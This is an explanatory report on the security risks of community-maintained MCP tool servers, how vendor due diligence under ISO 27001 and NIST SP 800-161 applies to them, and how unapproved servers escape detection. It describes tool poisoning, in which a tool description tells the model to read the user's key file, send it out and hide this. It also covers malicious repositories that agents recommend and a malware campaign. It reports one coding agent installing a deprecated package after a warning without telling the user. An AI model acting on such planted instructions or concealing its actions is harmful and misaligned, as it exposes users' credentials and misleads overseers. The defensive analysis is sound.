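# Third-party risk from community-maintained AI tool servers: why vendor due diligence does not scale, and what could replace it

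## What tool servers are and who maintains them

A tool server is a program that lets an AI application do something outside the conversation, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending an email. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024 and that OpenAI and Google have since adopted. The standard defines how an application and a server exchange messages, so a developer can write a server once and any compatible application can use it. Many of these developers are individuals who publish their code in an open repository and have no agreement with the people who run it.

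Organisations assess each supplier of outside software before relying on it and keep checking afterwards, an established practice known as vendor due diligence. Whether this practice can work for tool servers depends on what these programs can access and who maintains them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to file a ticket about a broken export button on the reports page. The assistant is the client, the AI application that connects to tool servers. When it connected to the server for the team's issue tracker, it sent a standard request called `tools/list`, and the server returned its tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format. For example, a tool named `create_ticket` might have the description "Creates a ticket in the given project" and input fields for the project, title and text. The client gives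 these definitions to the model along with the user's message.

The model can only produce text and has no connection to the tracker, so it writes a call with the name `create_ticket` and the fields filled in. The client passes this to the server as a `tools/call` request. The server turns it into a request to the tracker's web API, attaches the access token the user supplied during set-up, and sends it. The tracker accepts the token, creates the ticket under the user's name and returns a ticket number, which the server passes to the client and the client passes to the model. The model then writes a reply to the user confirming that the ticket exists.

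The model chose the tool by reading its description, not its code, so the quality of a description can change what an AI agent does, as *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) points out. The tracker received only a valid token. If the server had used that token to delete forty tickets, the tracker's log would have attributed the deletions to the user.

Filing a ticket is a fairly low-stakes use of a tool. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 tools for the UK AI Security Institute and weighted them by downloads. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most do medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some move money.

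### On the user's machine or at a web address

A user typically adds a local server with one entry in a configuration file, which gives a command and its arguments. The command is often `npx`, which fetches and runs a JavaScript package, or `uvx`, which does the same for Python. It can also start a container, a packaged program with its own file system. For example, the public repository of RedisInsight, a database tool, contains a configuration file with an entry that starts a server for GitHub. The client reads the file, launches the program and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, a basic channel between two programs on one computer.

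A program started this way runs with the user's permissions. In *Every 10th MCP server is one person*, Chi describes it as unread code with the user's shell credentials, files and browser cookies. Chi writes for Archestra, a company that sells protection against this problem, but the description is accurate for any ordinary process on a laptop. Kraishan (2026) adds in *Same Name, Different Server* that a server on an office laptop can contact internal systems that outsiders cannot. Running the server in a container limits its access to the folders, connections and tokens that the configuration grants.

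A hosted server runs on somebody else's computers, and the client connects to it at a web address. The server cannot open the user's files, but it receives the arguments the model writes, which may well include the contents of a file, and often a token too. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off in which running the code locally keeps credentials under the user's control, while hosting saves set-up work but gives control to the operator. Neither arrangement is clearly safer in general. A malicious local server can read the user's whole home directory, while a malicious hosted server receives only what the client sends it. However, the user cannot inspect the hosted server's running code, and any token sent to it is then on a stranger's machine.

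Tool servers that users install and those they reach at a web address are both common. In Kraishan's August 2026 snapshot of the MCP Registry, the official public list of tool servers, 73.1% of version records pointed to an installable package and 35.9% to a web address, so at least 9% offered both.

### Where people find servers

Three different sorts of place "list" tool servers, and people easily confuse them.

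Package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) are general-purpose public stores of code that existed long before MCP. Stein calls them the default route for local servers. When `npx` runs, it gets the program from npm.

Each entry in the MCP Registry contains a name, a description and a pointer to a package or web address, but no code or tool definitions. Anyone can publish an entry. Kraishan checked all 72,606 version records and found no tool definitions, because the Registry's format has no field for them. A reader can learn from the Registry where to get a server, but must run the server or read its source to learn what it will send to the model.

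Marketplaces are searchable catalogues that companies, communities and private individuals run independently. Some only link to repositories, while others, such as Smithery and Glama, also host servers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) collected listings from 17 marketplaces. The smallest, from the coding-assistant company Cline, had 199 entries, and the largest, mcpmarket.cn, had 137,327. After checks, 368,754 listings remained, covering 124,267 distinct projects, so the average project appeared about three times. A server's presence in several marketplaces is therefore poor evidence that several people have looked at it. A few operators run curated catalogues, selecting or reviewing servers before listing them.

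### How many there are, and who looks after them

The size of the ecosystem depends on what is counted. The MCP Registry held 21,643 servers in August 2026. Tounoussi and colleagues combined directories, package registries and code search and found 78,302 candidate projects, some of which are surely false positives. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 repositories that mentioned MCP on GitHub, the main public host for source code, in June 2026. These included clients and ordinary applications. To filter out toy projects, the researchers removed empty and inactive repositories, then kept those with at least three stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of interest), three contributors or 50 commits (recorded changes to the code). This left 33,319. Requiring all three would have left only 3,703.

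The number of projects with any visible community is in the low thousands, and larger counts include many projects without one. In the Registry, the median server has one star, and 7,156 servers have none. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that fewer than half of 17,630 marketplace entries were valid projects. The rest were mostly placeholders, copies and abandoned experiments.

The tail is also growing quickly. Almost half of the 33,319 repositories date from January 2026 or later, with 4,026 created in March. AI coding tools are probably part of the reason. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026, using a method that detects only projects that leave a labelled trace. One person can now publish servers faster than they could write them by hand. Chidambaram and colleagues found a single account with 295 repositories that looked as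 if they could have come from a template.

Most of these projects belong to personal accounts. Of the 28,325 repositories whose owners Chidambaram and colleagues tabulated, 21,548 (about 76%) belonged to personal accounts and 6,777 (about 24%) to organisation accounts. Tang and colleagues, who did not filter out the thinnest projects, put the organisations' share between roughly 15% and 19%, depending on the group of repositories. Even these figures slightly overstate company backing, since anyone can open an organisation account on GitHub without a company behind it.

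It is much less clear how many servers depend on a single maintainer (the person who controls a project's code and releases), and the two figures in circulation are both unreliable. Chi's figure is one in ten, but Chi seems to have sorted Archestra's catalogue by quality score and described the bottom tenth, which would be 10% of the catalogue however many maintainers its projects had. Chi does not say how many higher-scoring projects are also run by one person. AgentRank, an anonymous index, gives a figure of 97% of 25,632 repositories in *The State of MCP Servers & Agent Tools in 2026* (2026). That would leave only about 770 with more than one contributor, which is difficult to believe. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) had already verified 2,297 projects with a median of four contributors, so more than 1,100 projects had at least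 four.

Their sample is skewed the other way, toward popular projects. Its median project has 156 stars, and the typical team has two to five active people. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) gives a less favorable picture. It started with 1,774 repositories from two well-known catalogues. To select only those that people actively use and maintain, it excluded projects with fewer than five contributors, fewer than 100 commits, very few stars and forks, or no open issues, which left 473.

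Contributor counts are unreliable because they include automated accounts and strangers who once fixed a typo. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore set their threshold at three people instead of two. It is sensible to assume that a server picked at random from the long tail has only one maintainer, though nobody has measured this properly.

Stein classed servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal, Stripe and GitHub, as "official". These servers supply 8,469 of the 177,436 tools, under 5%, but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Attention is similarly concentrated, with ten of the 2,874 servers in O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* holding 45.7% of all stars. The download figures cover only the fifth of servers that Stein could match to npm or PyPI, and they count installations, many of them by developers trying things out. Still, they suggest that a typical installation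 is of a company's server, although 33 million downloads were of other servers.

The two groups differ in professionalism, but also in whether using their servers gives a new party access to the customer's data. A payment company that publishes a server for its own service already holds that data and issued the token. If an individual writes the server instead, that person can see the token and everything that passes through. The distinction does not hold for every official server. Microsoft's popular Playwright server, for example, drives a web browser, and Microsoft does not own the sites the browser visits.

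People use the individual's version anyway, often because it came first. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024, ten days after the protocol's release. Anthropic built a calendar tool into its own assistant the following April, and OpenAI followed in August. In other cases, no server obviously stands out. Tang and colleagues found 18 interchangeable tools for sending an email through Gmail, with names like `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. Some came from companies and some from individuals. Their repositories had between zero and 1,015 stars and had last been updated 15 to 480 days earlier. The model receives only a name and a paragraph of text for each tool. Any developer, research group or company can publish a server, according to *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), and quality may vary widely.

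### Three ways a server can do harm

As with any software library, the code may be malicious from the start or become malicious after somebody else takes over the project. Chi gives the example of the npm package event-stream, whose maintainer passed it to a stranger in 2018. The stranger added code that stole cryptocurrency wallets. *Exposed by Design* (2026) compares the MCP ecosystem to npm's early years, with rapid growth, many little-used packages by single authors and very little security review. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that malicious servers are cheap to build and hard for users to recognise.

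The code may also simply be flawed. Tang and colleagues ran an automated checker over tool code and found, for example, two genomics tools that passed unchecked input to system commands. Estimates of how common such weaknesses are vary considerably with the scanner used. Unchecked input matters more in a tool server than in most libraries because a model writes the input, possibly after reading a web page or email from an attacker.

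The remaining danger, tool poisoning, has no counterpart in an ordinary library. The author of a server hides instructions to the model inside a tool definition. For example, a tool that adds two numbers might have correct code but a description that tells the model to read the user's file of access keys before using any tool, include the contents in its next call, and avoid mentioning this because it would confuse the user. The client gives the model every definition it has received, so this text can influence the model while it is working with a different, trustworthy server, even if the addition tool is never used. A reviewer who checks only what the code does will find nothing wrong.

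Kraishan scanned 14,353 servers for poisoned tool definitions and detected none. However, the scanner extracted definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and it looked for phrasings like those in published demonstrations, so it would miss disguised instructions. Crude copies of the known attack do not seem to be widespread, but the scan provides little evidence about more careful ones.

Someone checking a tool server has to examine its code, the code it depends on, and the text it gives to the model. An organisation buying a ticketing connector from a software company would pass much of that work to the seller through questions and a contract. But a developer can give a community-maintained server the same access to the ticket tracker by adding one line to a configuration file, and that server may be maintained by one person in their spare time. It is then unclear who checks the code before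 it receives an access token, or how.

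## How vendor due diligence works under ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-161

A company that buys software usually cannot see how the seller writes it, who has access to the seller's systems, or whose code the seller has reused. *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an information asymmetry between buyers and suppliers. Vendor due diligence reduces this asymmetry through research before the purchase, a written contract, and checks that continue until the relationship ends.

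SP 800-161 is guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, covers many of the same topics. In both, a supplier is an outside party that provides a product or service, usually under an agreement. This description is a poor fit for a volunteer who publishes a tool server.

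### What the two standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 has a compulsory part, Clauses 4 to 10, and a flexible part, Annex A. The clauses describe a management system, meaning how an organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An organisation that claims conformity must meet every requirement in these clauses, according to the scope text in Genorma's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2022). Annex A is a reference list of controls, which are measures that reduce a risk. Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* counts 93 of them.

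An organisation does not have to adopt all 93 controls in Annex A. It assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and checks its choice against Annex A to make sure it has not missed anything necessary. It records the result in a Statement of Applicability, which must list the chosen controls, the reason for each, whether each is in place, and the reason for leaving out any Annex A control. For example, a firm that uses no cloud services could leave out control 5.23, which covers them.

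ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation decide how much checking a particular supplier risk deserves, as long as it can defend the decision to an auditor. The standard contains no fixed questionnaire for suppliers, so two certified companies may treat their suppliers quite differently.

SP 800-161 is over 300 pages long and much more specific than ISO 27001. It takes controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adds notes on how to apply them to suppliers. Much of it is written for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it voluntarily. SP 800-161 also calls for each organisation to adapt the guidance to its size, resources and risks.

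Neither standard has had a new edition in 2025 or 2026. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), the amendment to the 2022 text of ISO/IEC 27001, concerns climate change. JIPDEC's *ISO/IEC 27000 ファミリー規格について* (2025), a Japanese status report on the responsible committee, shows no revision of ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 27002 under way in September 2025 and none expected by March 2026. ISO/IEC 27002 explains the controls in more detail. Bright Defense, a compliance company, describes the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 as current in 2026.

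NIST last edited SP 800-161 on November 1, 2024, to fix errors and clarify some passages. It has since added supporting material, including a fillable version of the supplier questionnaire in December 2025 and a short guide to the minimum research a buyer should do on a supplier (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026). The guide covers foreign ownership or influence, provenance, resilience, basic security practices and the supplier's own suppliers. It builds on SP 800-161 and does not replace it. Neither ISO 27001 nor SP 800-161 has controls specific to tool servers. Both predate MCP, although the last edit to SP 800-161 came less than four weeks before MCP's release.

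### Seven steps, from purchase to exit

The controls in both documents fit a common sequence of seven steps, although neither document presents due diligence as one numbered list. In the table below, the ISO numbers refer to Annex A.

| Step | ISO/IEC 27001 | SP 800-161 | Evidence, and who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the supplier | 5.9, 5.19, 8.19 | CM-8, CM-11, SR-13 | Purchase records and software inventories, from the buyer |
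| Rate its criticality | 5.19 | RA-9, SR-13 | An account of the data, access and dependence involved, from the team that will use the product |
| Assess it | 5.19, 5.21, 5.23 | SR-3, SR-5, SR-6 | Questionnaire answers, certificates and audit reports, from the supplier; public records, from the buyer's research |
| Agree terms | 5.20, 5.23 | SA-4, SA-9, SR-3, SR-8 | A signed contract, from both parties |
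| Monitor it | 5.22 | SA-4, SR-6 | New audit reports and incident notices, from the supplier; logs, from the buyer |
| Manage changes | 5.22, 8.19 | CM-8, CM-11, SR-6 | Notices of changes, from the supplier; test results and updated inventories, from the buyer |
| End the relationship | 5.20, 5.23 | SA-9 | Confirmation of deleted data, from the supplier; records of withdrawn access, from the buyer |

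Suppose a company wants to buy a hosted ticket tracker. The vendor also runs an MCP server that lets AI assistants create tickets. The vendor has a standard contract, a recent independent audit report and a security contact who answers email.

Identifying the supplier is mostly record-keeping. ISO 27001 control 5.9 requires an inventory of information and related assets, with an owner for each. In NIST's controls, CM-8 covers an inventory of hardware and software components, including version numbers and owners, and SR-13 covers a list of suppliers. For each direct supplier, that list must include the contract or order number, a description of its products or services, the systems that use them, and a criticality level. The ticketing company gets onto these lists almost automatically because somebody has to approve and pay its invoice.

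People can also install software without buying it, so both standards have controls on installation. ISO 27001 control 8.19 requires procedures for installing software on an organisation's operational systems. CM-11 covers programs that users install themselves, and SP 800-161 extends it to outsiders who use the organisation's systems, such as a supplier's staff. As evidence, the organisation has to produce its own record of approvals and an inventory of the software running on its machines.

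The team that wants the product then rates how much harm it could do. Control 5.19 requires a process for managing the risks of suppliers' products and services but does not prescribe a scale. NIST's RA-9 calls for a criticality analysis, and SP 800-161 supplies questions about whether the product has root access (full administrative control), whether it handles valuable data, whether a compromise could bring down a system, and whether there would be a reliable way to limit the damage. The supplier cannot answer most of these questions because the answers depend on how the buyer will use the product.

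In the example, the tracker will hold customers' names and descriptions of unfixed faults. The support team could not work without it for long. The team rates it high on a scale of low, moderate, high and critical, which justifies a thorough assessment.

### The assessment itself

In NIST SP 800-161, control SR-6 covers supplier assessments. NIST SP 800-161 recommends considering any information relevant to the security, quality or trustworthiness of a supplier and its products, and judging every supplier against the same core factors so that comparisons are fair. Under SR-3, the buyer does this work before awarding the contract, while it can still choose another supplier. Both SR-3 and ISO 27001's control 5.21 extend the assessment to the supplier's own suppliers.

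Appendix D of SP 800-161 contains a template for the assessment, with a questionnaire of 89 entries. The buyer completes 25 of them, two with the supplier's help if necessary, and the supplier or manufacturer completes the other 64. Those 64 include questions about background checks on staff, security training for developers, whether open-source code is checked before use, and how reported flaws are handled. Some concern physical goods, such as whether the supplier locks up completed parts. SP 800-161 describes the template as a toolbox from which a buyer picks what it needs, so a sensible buyer of a ticket tracker would skip the questions about physical goods.

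The ticketing company's security team can complete the rest in a few days, partly by copying answers it has given to other customers. It attaches its audit report and an ISO 27001 certificate. Boyens and colleagues encourage buyers to accept existing evidence like this, which saves both sides money, but warn that it may not cover a new product. The audit may have taken place before the ticketing company launched its MCP server. The buyer should therefore check the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability, and ask for a separate security test if the server falls outside them. Even a certificate with the right scope shows only that the company manages security in an orderly way, so the product may still have flaws.

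The assessor then uses the answers to rate the threat, based on how capable and motivated an attacker seems, and the vulnerability, based on how exposed the product is. A table in the template converts these two ratings into a likelihood. A second table combines the likelihood with the impact of a failure to give an overall exposure.

For the ticket tracker, an assessor might rate the threat as moderate and the vulnerability as low, which makes an incident unlikely. If the impact is rated high, the overall exposure is moderate. If the audit report had instead revealed a flaw that attackers could reasonably exploit, the vulnerability would be high, an incident would be highly likely, and the overall exposure would rise to high. The tables make assessments more consistent, but the quality of the result still depends on the assessor's judgement.

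Appendix E adds 18 baseline risk factors for federal agencies that must assess their suppliers under a 2018 law. Six concern the buyer's situation, such as the purpose of the product, the data it can access and how much the agency relies on it. The other 12 concern the product and the company behind it. Under "company information", for example, an assessor looks at years in business, ownership, staff numbers and financial reports. The cybersecurity factor includes past intrusions and unfixed vulnerabilities. Foreign ownership or influence has by far the longest list of warning signs, which reflects the law's focus on hostile states more than the ordinary concerns of a private company.

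An assessor can research many of these factors without the supplier's help. Boyens and colleagues expect information on them to be generally available from public sources, though its quality will vary. They advise recording when a search finds nothing, and they caution that a warning sign does not prove the risk is unacceptable. A small ticketing company with only three years of accounts might still be a good supplier if its audit report is strong and the buyer could switch to a competitor within a week.

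### After the assessment

Once the buyer is satisfied, the parties agree terms. Control 5.20 requires the organisation to agree relevant security requirements with each supplier, and SA-4 covers the same work in more detail. NIST SP 800-161 recommends terms that make the supplier prove periodically that it still meets the requirements, report vulnerabilities and incidents, and pass the relevant requirements on to its subcontractors. Under SR-8, the supplier should also have agreements with its own suppliers so that news of a problem is passed up the chain. SR-5 covers purchasing methods, such as choosing from a list of approved products. These measures may raise the price because the supplier has to pay for the extra testing and paperwork.

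The ticketing company signs a contract that requires it to report any breach within 72 hours, renew its audit every year and give 30 days' notice before it changes the tools on its MCP server. If it breaks these terms, the buyer can demand a correction, withhold renewal or terminate the contract. The company has a reason to comply because it could lose a paying customer.

ISO 27001's control 5.22 requires buyers to monitor suppliers' security practices and services regularly. NIST SP 800-161 recommends reassessing suppliers at fixed intervals and whenever something important changes, such as a product update, a reorganisation at the supplier or a political event in its country. The type of evidence should match the stakes, from a supplier's own declaration to a certificate or site visit. The ticketing company sends its new audit report each spring. When a researcher finds a flaw in the tracker,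 the security contact emails customers to explain it and give a date for the fix. The buyer also monitors its own logs, where it can spot an assistant creating tickets at three in the morning even if the supplier hasn't noticed.

Either the supplier or its product can change. If a larger firm buys the ticketing company, for example, the answers about ownership and staff are out of date and the buyer needs to repeat part of the assessment. Boyens and colleagues suggest watching public announcements for such changes as well as waiting for the supplier to report them.

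Product changes are more frequent. For software on the buyer's own machines, 8.19 calls for controlled installation, which in practice means testing and approving an update first. CM-8 then requires the buyer to update its inventory. The ticketing company hosts its server, so the buyer cannot hold back an update in the same way and depends on the 30 days' notice. If the company announces a new tool that deletes tickets, the buyer has a month to decide whether to let its assistants use it.

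When the relationship ends, the buyer needs to recover its data and close the supplier's access. ISO control 5.23 covers leaving a cloud service as well as choosing and using one. Under SA-9, the parties should agree in advance how to end the relationship safely, including how to remove data from the supplier's systems. Boyens and colleagues also recommend a right to terminate if the risk rises and nobody can reduce it to an acceptable level. The buyer of the ticket tracker exports its tickets, cancels the access tokens and removes the MCP server from its assistants' configuration. The ticketing company deletes its copy of the data and signs a statement confirming this. The buyer cannot verify the deletion directly, but it has the statement and a company it could sue.

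### Open-source software

In this example, the ticketing company provides much of the evidence because it employs people to do so. SP 800-161, by Boyens and colleagues, also covers software that does not come from such a company. It states that organisations must manage the risks of products they obtain outside the procurement process, and its leading example is open-source software.

In NIST SP 800-161, control CM-10 has a part specifically for open-source software. Under it, an organisation tracks what it uses, checks that the licence terms are acceptable, monitors how it redistributes the code, and periodically audits the project's supply chain. NIST SP 800-161 suggests basing this audit on public documents and the organisation's own experience of the project's updates and downloads. Under CM-7, an organisation may decide to allow open-source software only if it can examine the code and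 finds it acceptable.

CM-8 deals with the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components. An organisation can require an SBOM from a commercial supplier. If an open-source project has none, Boyens and colleagues give the organisation three options, and in each the organisation does or pays for the work. It can add SBOM generation to the project, contribute resources so that the project can add it, or generate an SBOM itself for each version it uses.

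NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* gives separate guidance on open-source components. It describes open-source projects as numerous and varied, and states that their provenance, integrity and upkeep are often "not well-understood or easy to discover". Provenance is the record of which source code and build process produced a piece of software. The recommendations are grouped into three increasingly demanding tiers.

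At the foundational tier, an organisation scans components for publicly known flaws and makes sure they come through secure channels from trustworthy repositories. The scan usually relies on software composition analysis, in which a tool lists a program's components and compares them with databases of reported vulnerabilities. It takes little effort and catches the common problem of an old library with a flaw that has since been fixed. It cannot find a flaw that nobody has reported, or malicious code in a newly published package.

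In the sustaining tier, an organisation also scans finished programs, since the build process can add components that do not appear in the source code. It maintains its own repository of vetted components, and its developers fetch code from there. For a tool server published on npm, a reviewer would examine one version and copy it into the internal repository. Employees' machines would install that copy, so a new release on npm would not affect them until somebody had reviewed it.

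The enhancing tier automates this route. Tools scan new components in a hardened internal repository or a sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) before any developer can use them. NIST also recommends programming languages and frameworks that prevent common types of flaws. Automation lets an organization handle many more packages, but a person still has to decide what to do with ambiguous results.

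None of these measures requires a response from the maintainer, so both standards allow for more than supplier questionnaires. NIST has detailed guidance for software that has no seller, and ISO's controls on inventories and installation apply wherever a program came from. An organisation that rejects every tool server because nobody will complete its questionnaire is following its own procedure, which neither standard requires.

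NIST's open-source guidance mainly covers components that developers build into a larger product, while a tool server is a complete program that an employee may run directly. The measures still transfer fairly easily, because an npm package passes through the same repository and scanner in both cases. However, these scanners examine only code, so somebody would still have to read the tool definitions for hidden instructions.

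## Servers installed without a purchase or an approval

An organisation can only assess a program it knows about. It learns about paid software from the invoice, but a free tool server produces no invoice, order or contract. A developer can get one running by pasting an entry into a configuration file and restarting the client.

The software installation controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-161 still apply, so a developer who adds a server without asking may well be breaking company policy. To enforce that policy, the organisation needs a way to detect the new server, which the protocol does not provide. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, includes "shadow" servers that developers or attackers add without approval, and notes that MCP has no mandatory registration or auditing.

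### How a server reaches a developer's machine

The developer may not even have written the entry. Many projects keep a list of servers in the repository, and many clients read it, so a colleague who downloads the code also gets the list. Tounoussi and colleagues found 9,200 such entries in public repositories and could match only 5,975 of them to a candidate server. Some of the unmatched entries may refer to private servers, and an entry does not prove that anybody runs the server. Still, a security team with the same files would often struggle to tell whose code the entries start.

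They could match the RedisInsight entry for GitHub, which runs `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`. Tounoussi and colleagues present the entry as a set-up example that an engineer could consult. Anthropic originally published the package as a reference server, but its repository is now archived and will receive no security updates, so an engineer who copied the example would install abandoned software.

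AI coding agents make the same mistake without an example to copy. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a November 2026 study by Glow Labs, a security company's research team. The researchers examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, one its owner no longer supports. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the package name from its model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

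Glow Labs looked only at sessions with a deprecated server, so the study cannot show how often agents choose one, and the 98% is not the share of all installations that go wrong. It does show that the bad choices come from agents using server names that were common when their models were trained. In Glow's example, a user typed "set up a GitHub MCP" and the agent did not choose the server that GitHub now maintains. The researchers saw the same pattern in several products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so a fault in one company's software is unlikely to explain it.

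Glow Labs also found four serious flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker who gets the agent to read malicious instructions can make the server start any program on the machine in place of the browser. The user approved only web browsing, but the client treats that as permission to start the program. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix the flaw. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use it.

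The deprecated packages that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. One machine can download a package many times, so this is not a count of users, and it does not distinguish downloads chosen by agents from those chosen by people. But 185,239 downloads of the GitHub package alone in one recent week is a lot for an abandoned program.

Telling the agent to check first does not reliably help. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm, received a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. Getting the name slightly wrong could be worse, because the agent might install malware. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) recorded a malicious npm package called `mcp-server-github`, which lacked the official package's prefix and sent details of the machine to an outsider during installation.

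An agent that searches the web may find a page that an attacker wrote for it. The security company Island found more than 800 malicious GitHub repositories posing as MCP servers or as skills, which are sets of instructions for agents. *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Gemini and ChatGPT, when asked for a free Walmart server, both listed the same malicious repository first. Claude Code relayed a malicious repository's installation steps in one run and refused to recommend it in others. The tests used a few chosen prompts, so they show that the attack can work but not how often it fails.

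A larger university study, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), examined 117,062 changes that agents and people made to dependencies on ordinary software libraries. Agents selected versions with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. That rate is fairly low, and the changes were in pull requests, which colleagues can review before accepting. A server that an agent adds to a laptop's configuration usually gets no such review.

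### Why existing security tools miss the server

Suppose an agent adds the old GitHub server to a client's configuration. When the client next starts, `npx` downloads the package into a cache folder and launches it with Node, a common program for running JavaScript. The server then opens an encrypted connection to GitHub. Most companies have three tools that might detect this, and Glow explains why none of them raises an alert.

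Endpoint monitoring records the programs, files and connections on a laptop and raises an alert when they resemble an attack. When a developer installs an AI tool server, it records a trusted program installing a public package, which developers do routinely. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested how well behaviour alone identifies unapproved AI agents. They wrote harmless programs that behaved exactly like agents but connected to services unrelated to AI. Two simple detection rules flagged all of them. The test used one workstation and synthetic agents, and a commercial product may have better rules. However, an approved server and an unapproved one can behave identically, so any rule about behaviour would also need a list of what the company has approved to tell them apart.

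A dependency scanner starts from a project's manifest, the file that lists the libraries it needs. The GitHub server is not in the manifest because it is a developer's tool, not part of the product. The scanner could also read MCP configuration files, but it would have to find them first. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to tool servers. The most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the applications that use files, and 23.5% of all the applications that could be classified kept some or all of their server list in a database. Even if a scanner had found the right entry, it would not have reported Glow's four flaws, because they have no CVE numbers, the public identifiers that scanners rely on.

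A software inventory lists installed applications, mainly from the records that installers leave. `npx` runs a server without an installer, so it leaves no such record. The inventory shows Node, which was probably already installed.

A hosted server leaves even less on the laptop, only a web address in the configuration. The company's network tools may record the connection, but they can identify the server only if they recognise the address. Microsoft's Defender for Cloud Apps compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications, including some MCP servers. Canale and Soulis point out that, by design, it cannot discover an application that is not in the catalogue. A server that one person put online last week is likely to be missing from it.

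### Malware that runs before any approval prompt

Some clients ask the user to approve each tool call, but this does not fully make up for the lack of an earlier check. Majeed and colleagues found such a prompt in only 37.2% of the applications they studied. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported a campaign it named MIOU, which worked even against clients that have the prompt.

The attackers published two servers on GitHub, advertised as a way to check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. A user had to download the code and add it to a client such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), a few lines attached to the server's main function started a hidden task as soon as the client launched the server. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server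 fetched an encrypted payload about 18 seconds later. The payload stole data and replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied with one of the attackers' own. All of this could happen before the model called a tool, so the user had nothing to approve or refuse. The attack did not use tool poisoning, and a reviewer who read only the tool definitions would have missed it.

The 23 substitute addresses had received about $49,900, with the first payments in February. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), Apiiro did not publish a victim count, and only two of the campaign's 36 active repositories were MCP servers. The MCP servers themselves may therefore have earned the attackers very little.

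MIOU also undermines the quick check that careful developers might make before installing something. One of its repositories came first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches Apiiro tried. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from a single batch. A bot wrote nearly all of the 26,511 commits, which made the projects look active. Because users copied the code straight from GitHub, scanners that watch npm and PyPI had no package to examine.

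### How many servers run without approval

Independent researchers do not appear to have counted the unapproved servers inside organisations. The closest figure comes from Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026), which reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Snyk sells tools for managing this risk, and its sample includes early adopters of its own product, so the share at a typical company could be lower. More importantly, Snyk did not separate the servers an employer had approved from those it did not know about.

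Surveys suggest that many employees would not ask for approval. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. Most of this use was probably typing into chatbots. Unapproved servers are likely common among developers, but any precise percentage would be a guess.

### Rebuilding the inventory

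A security team can recover much of the missing information from the AI clients' configuration files. Claude Code, Cursor and other popular clients keep these files in known places in the user's profile, and each entry includes the command that starts the server. A script could collect the entries from every company laptop overnight. Purchase records rarely show what is actually running, so the entries are more useful in that respect.

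Canale and Soulis built a free detector for Windows that combines these files with running programs, network connections and installation records. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds, so a company can run it every hour. The version they tested does not read server lists stored inside individual projects, which colleagues share along with the code. It also cannot inspect containers or the Linux environment that many developers run inside Windows. It detected an intermittently running agent in about one scan in three. Continuous logging of new processes would catch more short-lived programs, but it produces far more data and does not show what is configured but has not started.

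Their paper also gives a simple model of why finding these tools matters. If each of *N* employees adds *κ* unapproved tools a month, and the organisation retires a share *δ* of the total each month, the total settles at *κN*/*δ*. For example, if 100 developers each add one server every two months and the organisation retires 5% of the total each month, it ends up with 1,000 servers. Raising that share to 25% through better discovery would reduce the total to 200. Canale and Soulis add that the total could grow exponentially if AI agents create tools that create others faster than the organisation removes them, but they know of no measurement of that rate.

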